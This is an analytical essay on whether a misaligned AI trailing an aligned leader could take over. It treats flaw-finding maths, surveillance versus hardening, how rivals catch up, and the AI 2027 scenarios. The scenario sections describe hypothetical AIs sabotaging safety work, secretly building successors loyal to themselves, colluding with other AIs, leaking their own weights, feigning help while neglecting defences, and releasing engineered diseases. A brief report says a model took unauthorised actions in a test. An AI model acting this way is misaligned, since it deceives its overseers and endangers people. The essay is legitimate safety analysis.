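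The software model counts flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, the attacker finds 100p flaws on average. The defender misses a fraction 1 − p of those, which leaves an average of 100p(1 − p) open to attack.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Flaws open to attack, on average | Chance that at least one is open | Average with 20 deeper flaws, if a stronger attacker finds half |
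|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% | 11 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% | 10.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

When both sides search badly, they seldom find the same flaws. If each side has a 10% chance of finding each of 100 flaws, the attacker finds ten on average, and the defender has found only one of those. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this kind of reasoning that defenders achieve little by looking for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree when effort is low, but not when it is high enough for the defender to find nearly every flaw.

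An attacker that needs only one flaw remains dangerous until p is very close to 1. At p = 0.9, the average number of open flaws has fallen from 25 to 9, but the chance that none are open is less than one in ten thousand. Even at p = 0.99, the attacker will find a way in more often than not. Defenders have to find almost every flaw or set up their systems so that one flaw is not enough to get in.

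A head start helps the leader because its systems find more flaws than the late entrant's do. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds half of them, the late entrant will find, on average, 25 that the leader has missed. If the leader finds 90 percent and the late entrant finds 50 percent, that number falls to 5. If the late entrant then reaches 90 percent while the leader reaches 99, it falls below one.

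The last column adds 20 deeper flaws that systems at the leader's level cannot find. These do no harm if the late entrant is at the same level, because it cannot find them either. But a stronger late entrant that finds half of them has 10 more flaws to exploit, even if it is no better than the leader at finding the ordinary ones. The leader can no longer bring the total to zero by searching harder with its old systems. To repair the deeper flaws in time, it needs systems that can find them before the late entrant has such systems. Its earlier repairs do not help with these flaws.

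The calculation also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Systems that search in the same way tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender. If the overlap were complete, the number of open flaws at p = 0.5 would be zero instead of 25. A late entrant that had copied the leader's model might therefore be easier to defend against than one that had developed its own.

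The model has a single round, in which nobody writes new code and finding a flaw counts as fixing it. In practice, people have to install the fix, and programmers keep adding flaws. If programmers add ten flaws a month and catch half before release, five more reach users every month, even if defenders have fixed every flaw in the old code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage in the long run if defenders could find large majorities of the flaws faster than new ones appear.

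Against some kinds of attack, defenders may never reach the stage at which investment helps them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, they are sure to reach it if they can eventually cover every point of attack and a fully covered point yields the attacker almost nothing. They might also reach it in other ways. Missile defence probably never gets there, because interceptors would get in each other's way if ships tried to fill the sky with them. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 2 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms, and they leave pathogens and persuasion-based hacking for later work.

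### Armour or police

Defenders who cannot protect every point can try to find attackers before they strike. Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, argues that an AI defending a home cannot wait to be attacked, because another AI could cut the power or destroy its processor with a laser. It would have to watch and control a far larger area, perhaps the whole world. Householders today don't have to do this because the electricity company looks after the power lines and the police look for attackers.

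Bostrom describes an extreme form of policing, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when someone seems to be preparing mass destruction. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Because the system would take many years to build and a new danger might give only hours or days of warning, he suggests that it may have to be in place before anyone has identified the danger. He acknowledges that it could make tyranny more likely and does not say whether it would be worth having.

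*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) responds to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather strengthen the defences of potential victims than try to find and stop every attacker. He argues that worldwide surveillance needs a single dominant power, because otherwise each country's attempt to watch the others looks like a threat and provokes a response. A powerful AI could also capture a central surveillance system and use it to attack, whereas it would gain much less from capturing an air filter. In his view, defences need not be perfect, because a good chance that a takeover would even partly fail could deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose. That risk might not deter an AI that expected its owners to shut it down anyway.

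Buterin is especially hopeful about software. He concedes that an attacker who alone had a superhuman bug-finder would discover many flaws. Once developers have such tools too, he expects them to find the bugs before they release the code. He expects some bugs to remain in unimportant programs and in places where people have trouble specifying what they want, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

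He also wants AI capabilities to spread widely, because he thinks defence is unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. This makes good sense if the leading developer is misaligned, but if it is aligned, spreading capabilities shortens its lead over a careless rival.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that armour is better where people have the choice. But he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because it is not feasible to give everyone body armour good enough to prevent it. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful systems at any time are aligned, and that it may be all right if weaker ones are not. By that standard, a late misaligned entrant is tolerable only while it remains weaker than an aligned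 leader.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone would build these defences in time. If defensive AI always stays ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged? Individuals and organisations can at least start on these defences without waiting for a government. A hospital can repair its own software or buy its own filters, though it can do little about a laboratory on another continent.

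Software is probably the best case for armour over policing. It has a finite number of flaws, copying a repair costs almost nothing, and police have little hope of finding every intruder. Encryption is an even better case, because it protects a message without anyone knowing who might try to read it. Cleaning indoor air is also a form of armour, although buildings are much slower to change than programs. Defences against disease also need some policing, because companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order before there is a pathogen to filter out.

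Policing is a good way to control nuclear weapons, because no armour protects a city and the materials are scarce enough for inspectors to track. Bostrom gives useful tests for whether policing would work in other cases: how long the attacker needs to prepare, whether anyone can see the preparations, and whether they look different from things people want to allow. A secret robot factory would be fairly easy to police if it needs a great deal of electricity, but hard to police if it looks like any other warehouse. Training a very powerful AI also takes time and large numbers of specialised chips, so governments could watch for it. The finished model becomes much harder to find once it is small enough to copy onto ordinary rented computers.

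## Ways a late entrant could differ in capability

A late entrant would be easiest to prepare for if it reached the leader's level six months later with a system of the same kind. A real entrant might skip alignment work, copy the leader, train more cheaply, find a better method or specialise in one dangerous field. The misaligned system could also come from the leader itself.

### No alignment cost

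A careless developer can use what it saves on alignment to catch up with the leader. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says developers will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it.

Making a model safer can reduce its capability, and researchers have measured a small part of this effect. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training two reasoning models to refuse harmful requests lowered their reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Training on a different set of examples reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

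Much of this loss in reasoning accuracy seems avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote the safety examples to resemble the model's own answers. Compared with ordinary training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with one dataset and 21.2 percent with another, and the models remained about as safe. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a method meant to avoid the loss altogether, partly by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty. But refusing harmful requests is a much narrower goal than behaving well when nobody is watching, so these results are weak evidence of how much full alignment would reduce a model's capability.

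Safety precautions also take leaders time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

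If each new generation delayed the leader by six weeks and the late entrant not at all, a 26-week lead would shrink to 2 weeks after four generations. But a company can continue its other research while it delays one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. At 3 days per generation, the lead would shrink by 12 days over four generations.

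The leader can reduce its handicap by finding alignment methods that take fewer resources and sharing them freely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that other companies adopt good safety practices partly because they compete for the same staff. Governments could also require every developer to do alignment work. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Neither measure would affect a developer that refuses to use the shared methods and is beyond the reach of the law.

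### Copying the leader

Late entrants can avoid much of the leader's research by copying its results. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. Even an announcement can help. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing power per answer, which made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

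Leading AI developers now publish less about how they build their models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They say such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. If AI systems took over the research, fewer people would have this knowledge to leak.

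In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic says this takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals from doing this. Stealing a model's parameters, or weights, is much worse for the leader, because the thief has the same model as soon as it is copied.

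A stolen copy of an aligned model may well obey the thief, but it isn't necessarily misaligned. The danger increases if the thief trains it further. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, training models to reason made them less safe, so they needed safety training afterwards. A developer who trained an aligned model to be more capable and skipped the safety training could accidentally make it misaligned.

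To prevent copying, the leader can guard its parameters, publish less and watch for customers collecting outputs for distillation. Anthropic also wants governments to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. But the leader can't strengthen the world's defenses without letting many people use its systems, and every answer it sells could help train a rival. Forethought expects companies to compete fiercely to sell AI services abroad, so a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make.

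### Cheaper training

Even if nobody copies the leader, the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because computing became cheaper and better algorithms needed less of it.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of falling training costs. In the access effect, more developers can afford a given level of performance. In the performance effect, every developer can get better performance for the same money. For example, if a dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective computing each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $1 million in about 3.4 years. A late entrant could then match the leader's current model for $1 million, but the leader could still spend $100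 million and get 100 times as much effective computing as that sum buys today.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest spenders to discover most dangerous capabilities first. Their "critical period" for building defences is much the same as Toner's adaptation buffer. Lower costs also increase the number of developers who might be careless. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent with three developers and 92 percent with fifty.

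The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending now improves them very little. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will have a similar effect on language models. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows 3.57-fold each year. Chips and algorithms improve for both, so effective computing power grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. They calculate that the gap in how well the two models predict text widens for about three years and then shrinks, falling below half its peak by year ten.

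The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Models that are cheap to run have quickly approached the best ones on a standard test, but the gap between small models and the best seems constant or growing. The paper also leaves open whether its result holds when AI systems learn from their own trial and error instead of from human text.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones depends on how people measure capability. On any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100, they eventually converge. On a measure without one, the gap usually remains. Two systems that get 99 percent and 99.99 percent of steps right would look almost equal on a test. In a 500-step plan that fails after any mistake, the first would succeed less than 1 percent of the time and the second about 95 percent. Fogelson and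 colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

A takeover could involve some capabilities that have a ceiling and others that may not. Designing a disease has something like a ceiling, because once the disease is deadly enough, more design skill adds little. Running a secret campaign for months without a mistake has no obvious ceiling, so a leader that kept spending more could stay ahead. Relative skill also matters in a direct contest. Pilz and colleagues point out that a trader only slightly faster than everyone else can take most of the profit, and much the same might be true of two systems competing for control of a computer network.

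### A new method

A late entrant could jump ahead by finding something the leader has missed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin calls this a "magic leap". His examples are nanotechnology, a better algorithm, or a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Whoever found it first could use it to find other improvements before anyone else and then take over.

Figures from Gundlach and colleagues give a rough idea of how large such a jump would be. If the leader's effective computing grows 14-fold a year, a hundredfold gain equals about 21 months of progress. A late entrant that was 6 months behind would then be about 15 months ahead.

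In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano doubts that sharp jumps like this are likely. He thinks Yudkowsky expects them partly because of a poor analogy with the evolution of primates. He also criticises Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. In a large industry, many teams look for the same improvements, so one team is less likely to find a big improvement that all the others have missed.

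Pilz and colleagues note that language models have improved abruptly at some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, after a small increase in computing power. But most such improvements are gradual when examined closely, and large developers usually achieve them first because they have more computing power and can hire more researchers. A trailing developer could still make such a discovery first, but on this evidence the leader is more likely to.

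The leader can use its AI systems to search for new methods, and it can copy a rival's discovery if it finds out in time. Because it has more chips, it might soon be ahead again. But a misaligned system might keep its discovery secret. Defences that work without outsmarting the attacker, such as encryption and air filters, would then be more dependable than AI guards that were no longer more capable than the attacker.

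### Strength in one dangerous field

A late entrant could be far behind the leader overall and still be dangerous in one field. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for specialised biological tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year. At the 10¹⁷ operations per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues assume, this much computing costs about $1,000. Developers would also need suitable data and people who knew how to use it.

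The comparison with AlphaFold shows that a lead in spending might matter little in a narrow field, although AlphaFold is not a weapon. Having a better model for the same task may not help either. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent protein predictor might not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Anthropic worries that AI models could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas building defences would take years even if all went well.

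A protein predictor has no plans and could not govern after helping someone cause a pandemic, so the danger to humanity's control comes from combining it with a more general system. A misaligned AI that was too weak to design a disease itself could use a specialised tool to design one, then threaten to release it. The late entrant might therefore need much less general ability than the leader's systems have.

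The leader has to compare itself with possible attackers separately in each field, because an average across fields hides the one where an attacker is ahead. Anthropic recommends safety testing for all sufficiently capable models and welcomes recent industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones, such as models from startups and universities. Such an exemption would need care, because a small biological model might be highly capable in biology but weak at everything else.

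### The leader's own next generation

The first misaligned system at a new level of capability might come from the leading developer. Aligning one generation of systems doesn't guarantee that the next will be aligned, especially if the developer is rushing to stay ahead.

Comparing lead time with hardening time assumes that aligned systems reach each level of capability before misaligned ones, so that defenders can use them to prepare. If the leader's next generation is misaligned, no aligned system has reached its level, so the lead time is zero and the best aligned system available for defense is a generation weaker than the attacker.

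The new system might also start with access that an outsider would have to steal. A developer may give its best model access to its code, computers and safety research. If the leading developer is using its models to repair the world's software, customers may install whatever the new model writes. A misaligned model could then add flaws instead of removing them.

Leading developers have already had trouble with their own models, though nothing like a takeover, so such trouble is not limited to careless developers that are months behind. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks for similar reasons.

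Christiano expects developers to train AI continuously as it becomes more intelligent, instead of aligning a weak system and hoping that its good behaviour survives a huge jump. An aligned model could then help check a successor only slightly stronger than itself. This depends on the steps staying small, but *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research could make capability grow faster than people can understand or control it.

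Better alignment scores might also be misleading. Fogelson and colleagues suggest measuring expected harm, which is how often a model misbehaves multiplied by how much damage it does each time. If each generation misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much damage per incident, expected harm grows by half with each generation. After four generations it is about five times as high, even though the models misbehave only a sixteenth as often.

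The leader can test each new model before putting it to work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, then wait a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90, before using the model for anything except safety testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when the new model could stop another model that was already causing damage. More capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, so a model that passed a short test might still be misaligned.

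Waiting also gives other developers time to catch up. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

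They consider 126 days too short to give Amodei the extra year or two he hopes for. But a developer with a 6-month lead that waited that long alone would use up more than two thirds of its lead. Going faster keeps careless rivals further behind, but it leaves less time to check that the next model is aligned. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so he would seek an international agreement.

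### How growth changes the value of a lead

How much a 6-month lead matters depends on how capability grows. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, whereas faster-than-exponential growth makes a small lead increasingly large.

If capability doubles every 6 months, a leader that is 6 months ahead always has twice the late entrant's capability. If capability instead grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula would give infinite capability, the same 6-month lead becomes a larger multiple as the leader nears T. When the leader is 12 months from T and the late entrant is 18 months from it, the leader is 18/12, or 1.5, times as capable. When they are 1 month and 7 months from T, the leader is 7 times as capable.

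Growth could also level off. The last row of the table assumes that the distance to a ceiling halves every 6 months.

| How capability grows | Leader's advantage earlier | Leader's advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| As 1/(T − t) | 1.5, at 12 months from T | 7, at 1 month from T |
| Levels off towards a ceiling | 1.33, at 80% of the ceiling | 1.01, at 99% of the ceiling |

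If both developers' capabilities double at the same steady rate, the leader keeps its advantage but does not become safer by waiting. A late entrant with half the leader's capability could take over only if attack were more than twice as easy as defence, or if the leader had a weakness it had not repaired in time. If alignment work stretched the leader's doubling time from 6 months to 7 while the entrant's stayed at 6, the entrant would draw level in 42 months.

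Faster-than-exponential growth makes it harder for a challenger that starts behind to overtake the leader openly, at least while the leader keeps its technology to itself. Forethought thinks such growth is plausible for whole economies, because AI can produce goods that pay for more AI workers, though it notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. Theft would be especially valuable under these conditions, since a stolen model could remove a sevenfold advantage in a day. The leader's next generation of AI would also be more worrying, because each step up could be larger than the last.

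If the rate of AI work is proportional to capability, the leader would do nearly five times as much research in the 6 months ending 1 month before T as in the 6 months ending 12 months before T. The extra research would help greatly with software repairs but much less with building work.

If capability growth levels off, the late entrant catches up with the leader, and only the defences already installed separate the two. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer with more chips could still run more copies of its models for defence. The extra copies would help search for intruders, but they wouldn't protect people against a disease for which nobody had made a vaccine.

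Capability could also grow very fast and then stop. Suppose the leader follows the 1/(T − t) curve until it is 1 month from T and then reaches a ceiling. Its advantage over the late entrant rises from 1.5 to 7 in 11 months, then disappears during the next 6 as the late entrant reaches the same ceiling. If a 60-month programme to refit buildings began at the start of those 17 months, it would still have 43 months to run at the end of them.

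## The AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over its ending

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might transform the world within a few years. It has two endings, and the dispute concerns the one called the race ending, in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In that ending the misaligned system comes first, whereas in a late takeover it emerges after aligned AI has transformed the world. The dispute is still relevant because much of it concerns how much advantage a six-month lead gives.

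### The race ending

AI 2027 describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads the world in AI, with a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, two months behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain has a system, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it cares about people's wishes roughly as much as most people care about the wishes of insects. Staff find circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging safety work. A committee of executives and officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, because a pause might give China the lead.

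Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and the American government comes to trust it with more and more of the economy and the armed forces. China's leading system is misaligned too. The two systems secretly agree to share power through a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as part of a peace deal. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases engineered diseases in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

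### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin accepts most of this for the sake of argument, although he expects superhuman AI to take longer. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. In the scenario, cancer and ageing can be cured by 2029, and human minds can be uploaded to computers. Buterin argues that people in such a world would be much harder to infect than they are now. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors in buildings.

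Buterin thinks such measures, with faster tests and stronger immune defences, could stop known airborne diseases from spreading. He admits they wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), but he doubts either could produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

He sets three conditions for the defences to work. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, including protection against drones and disease. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to put up a defence.

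Buterin thinks governments might keep local control by choosing open-source, locally developed technology, or might lose it by all coming to depend on one security contractor.

On hacking, he points to a trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, though his figures come from a survey that an AI model compiled. He also cites progress in sandboxing, which isolates a program so that a flaw in it does less damage elsewhere, and early work on chips that people can inspect for tampering. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as humans. He says that if they can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than AI 2027 describes. That is a fair point about what is possible, but in the race ending those copies all work for the attacker.

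Buterin wants less centralised media and personal AI assistants loyal to their users, so that people can resist persuasion. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help analysing its messages from an assistant that was only slightly less intelligent. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and suspicious links is a modest beginning. He concedes that universal adoption would be very hard to achieve quickly, but thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some company staff.

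An assistant that looks for manipulation may be the wrong defence against Agent-5, because it might find little to report in advice that is nearly always good. *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 using ordinary lobbying and office politics, and says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo's main reply was that nobody in the race ending has an aligned AI. Humanity never learns to make AI systems loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal assistants to warn politicians and no friendly second-strongest system to install the filters. DeepCent's system might be strong enough to help, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would have no reason to trust it. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival system could prepare carefully and quickly enough to foil any particular attack. He and Buterin therefore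 disagree mainly about whether a trustworthy AI would be there to install the filters, and less about whether the filters would work.

People in the scenario could still ask OpenBrain's systems to build defences. Kokotajlo thinks the systems would make a show of funding impressive projects while neglecting the ones that could stop them. The AI researcher Tom Davidson was more hopeful that staff would notice. Staff could ask the AI and a group of human experts to separately list the 50 most promising defences. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and staff could train it not to. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would go to this much trouble.

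Kokotajlo compared OpenBrain's staff to the public today. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, he said, but they can't agree on whether its failure to adopt a particular reform is sinister. Lukas Finnveden answered that OpenAI would probably respond to pressure from the government and most of civil society, and that OpenBrain's staff had similar power over their AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if all the staff distrusted the system, but in his scenario the leaders trust it and perhaps a few junior employees don't. Davidson's test therefore has to happen early, while people with authority are still suspicious.

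More companies would not necessarily help. Finnveden argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter noted that even hundreds of companies would use similar methods and data, so their systems might go wrong in similar ways.

Davidson asked why none of these systems would side with people instead. A single defector could expose all the others, and people could offer it a reward backed by law. A system planning a coup would have to trust partners who were already lying and breaking the law. Finnveden supported offering such deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would offer the systems a large enough share of future resources, even if doing so would keep people safe. Once the systems became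 capable enough, people probably couldn't tell which ones were telling the truth about the others.

### What six months is worth

Kokotajlo feared that an aligned system at one of OpenBrain's rivals would lose if it were six months behind, because the stronger AI might think of an attack the defenders had missed or find a way to sabotage their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned system. Davidson thought a six-month delay seemed fine, because a takeover and the rollout of physical infrastructure would both take years.

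Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the lead in different ways. In the first half of 2028, Agent-5's copies experience the equivalent of a century, so a rival six months behind is about a century behind in thinking. But the scenario's robot economy would take about a year to double on its own, and if both sides' factories grew at that rate, a six-month lead would give the leader only about 1.4 times as many. Kokotajlo's fear therefore makes more sense if a clever plan can decide the outcome, and Davidson's confidence if a takeover needs a lot of construction. Faster construction would weaken Davidson's case. The authors think robot economies might eventually double in a few weeks, and with a doubling time of one month, a six-month lead would mean 64 times as many factories.

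The scenario's dates seem to give Davidson only partial support. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, about 30 months later, so a rival six months behind would have about 24 months to prepare. In that time it could repair a lot of software, but it could not finish a 60-month programme to refit buildings, even if AI cut the programme to 30 months.

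The attacker also decides when those 30 months end. Consensus-1 waits because it has no rival and becomes more certain of success as it gains power. If it saw an aligned rival installing filters everywhere, it would have a reason to strike sooner. AI 2027 also describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. If a rival reached the same level in June 2028, Agent-5 would already be advising most senior officials.

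Defenders might also survive the first attack but lose the war. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's measures could prevent a sudden, total victory, and thought a messy war was more realistic than the clean one in the scenario. But he pointed out that, besides having a power grid and networks that resist hacking, France would have to defeat an army of robots and drones from factories in both the United States and China. Buterin's condition about local control would help, since Consensus-1 might then have no single army to command. Finnveden doubted that police forces with their own AI could match a national military, though he thought a military might use systems from several companies.

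### With the aligned system first

If the aligned system comes first, Kokotajlo's objections about missing defenders and sabotage are much weaker, because the leading developer has an AI that can build the defences and isn't trying to undermine them. But in the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders mistakenly believe this about Agent-5 too. A developer that wrongly thinks its systems are aligned could be in the same position.

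If a six-month lead is decisive, an aligned leader should be safe from misaligned followers. If it isn't, both aligned defenders and misaligned attackers can survive being six months behind, and the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier between systems of similar strength.

| | Misaligned system is six months ahead | Misaligned system is six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is decisive | It takes over | The aligned leader can contain it |
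| The lead matters little and defence is easier | Defenders probably hold out | Defenders probably hold out |
| The lead matters little and attack is easier | Defenders are in serious danger | Defenders are in serious danger |

Buterin believes defence can become easier, so his view is hopeful whichever system arrives first. Kokotajlo thinks that offence generally beats defence with AI and that a six-month lead is probably too big to overcome. Together, these two claims make the order of arrival extremely important.

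A lead large enough for a misaligned AI to take over might not be large enough for an aligned AI to prevent a takeover. The misaligned AI needs only one plan that works, and it can lie to a government to carry it out. The aligned AI has to contain every dangerous system behind it while respecting the law and its owners' wishes.

Davidson argued that if Buterin is right that defenders can survive being behind, people should be much happier about a world in which only one laboratory solves alignment, because that laboratory could help protect everyone without being the leader. He also saw this as a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one, since nobody else could build the defences if the merged project got alignment wrong. Buterin worries about a single dominant AI for much the same reason, even if it seems aligned at first. Kokotajlo doesn't want one either, and would prefer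 countries to regulate AI development together.

Kokotajlo also guessed that aligning a system would delay a company by more than three months. He didn't explain the estimate, but it affects whether an aligned leader is likely. A company that starts 3 months ahead and spends 4 months on alignment ends up a month behind a careless rival. With leads as short as they are now, the order of events in the race ending may be more likely unless alignment takes less time or governments slow the careless companies down.

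### The other ending

The second ending of *AI 2027* has an aligned leader and a misaligned follower. The committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, does its reasoning in plain English so that staff can read it, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead. It recovers only because the president has made its American competitors sell it most of their computing power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. The scenario fits Kokotajlo's guess about how much alignment slows a developer down, but it isn't independent evidence, since he helped write it.

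By mid-2028, OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. DeepCent's system is slightly weaker and misaligned, but Chinese leaders trust it. It secretly offers to betray them in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, and the Americans accept. *AI 2027*'s own summary says the United States can get a favourable deal because the Chinese system is less capable and has less computing power.

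Humanity survives a misaligned follower in this ending because the follower expects to do better from a deal than from a war. Hardening contributes little, since the Chinese government could give its own AI an army even if OpenBrain's system fixed every flaw in American software. The authors don't recommend this path, and say they wrote it as the most likely way for humans to keep control from the same starting point.

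*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (Veld, 2026), written with the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, explores a closer race, in which OpenBrain's American rivals are only a month behind and one of them builds an aligned system called Elara-3. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with China's misaligned system. After the American government shuts Agent-4 down, it leaks its own parameters onto the internet. More than a dozen countries start using it, partly because they fear American dominance.

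The two misaligned systems estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over. They expect Elara-3 to outclass them soon, because the United States has far more computing power to improve it. Even so, they get three quarters of the resources in space, because they have biological weapons, control parts of several armies, and are more willing than people to risk destruction. Elara-3 would probably win an all-out war, but it settles to avoid the deaths. People keep the Earth and the remaining quarter of the resources in space.

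Reaching this settlement requires shutting down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months and inspecting what remains. Veld notes that the tools for checking compliance work only because people invested in them beforehand. These tools are a kind of defence that takes time to become effective.

### Scenarios as evidence

Writing events down in order makes it easier to see what an argument leaves out. Buterin asked why nobody else's defences had improved, and Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined OpenBrain and DeepCent buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028. The race ending barely discusses this, and the ending would be much less convincing if a strong independent company survived.

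Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a three-to-five-page scenario running to about 2035, and set Davidson a similar challenge. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the AI that protects officials from persuasion, because nobody could build it before 2028 and by then Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried. Such a scenario would have to explain who builds this AI, why they start and how they finish in time. Buterin's essay does not explain any of these in detail.

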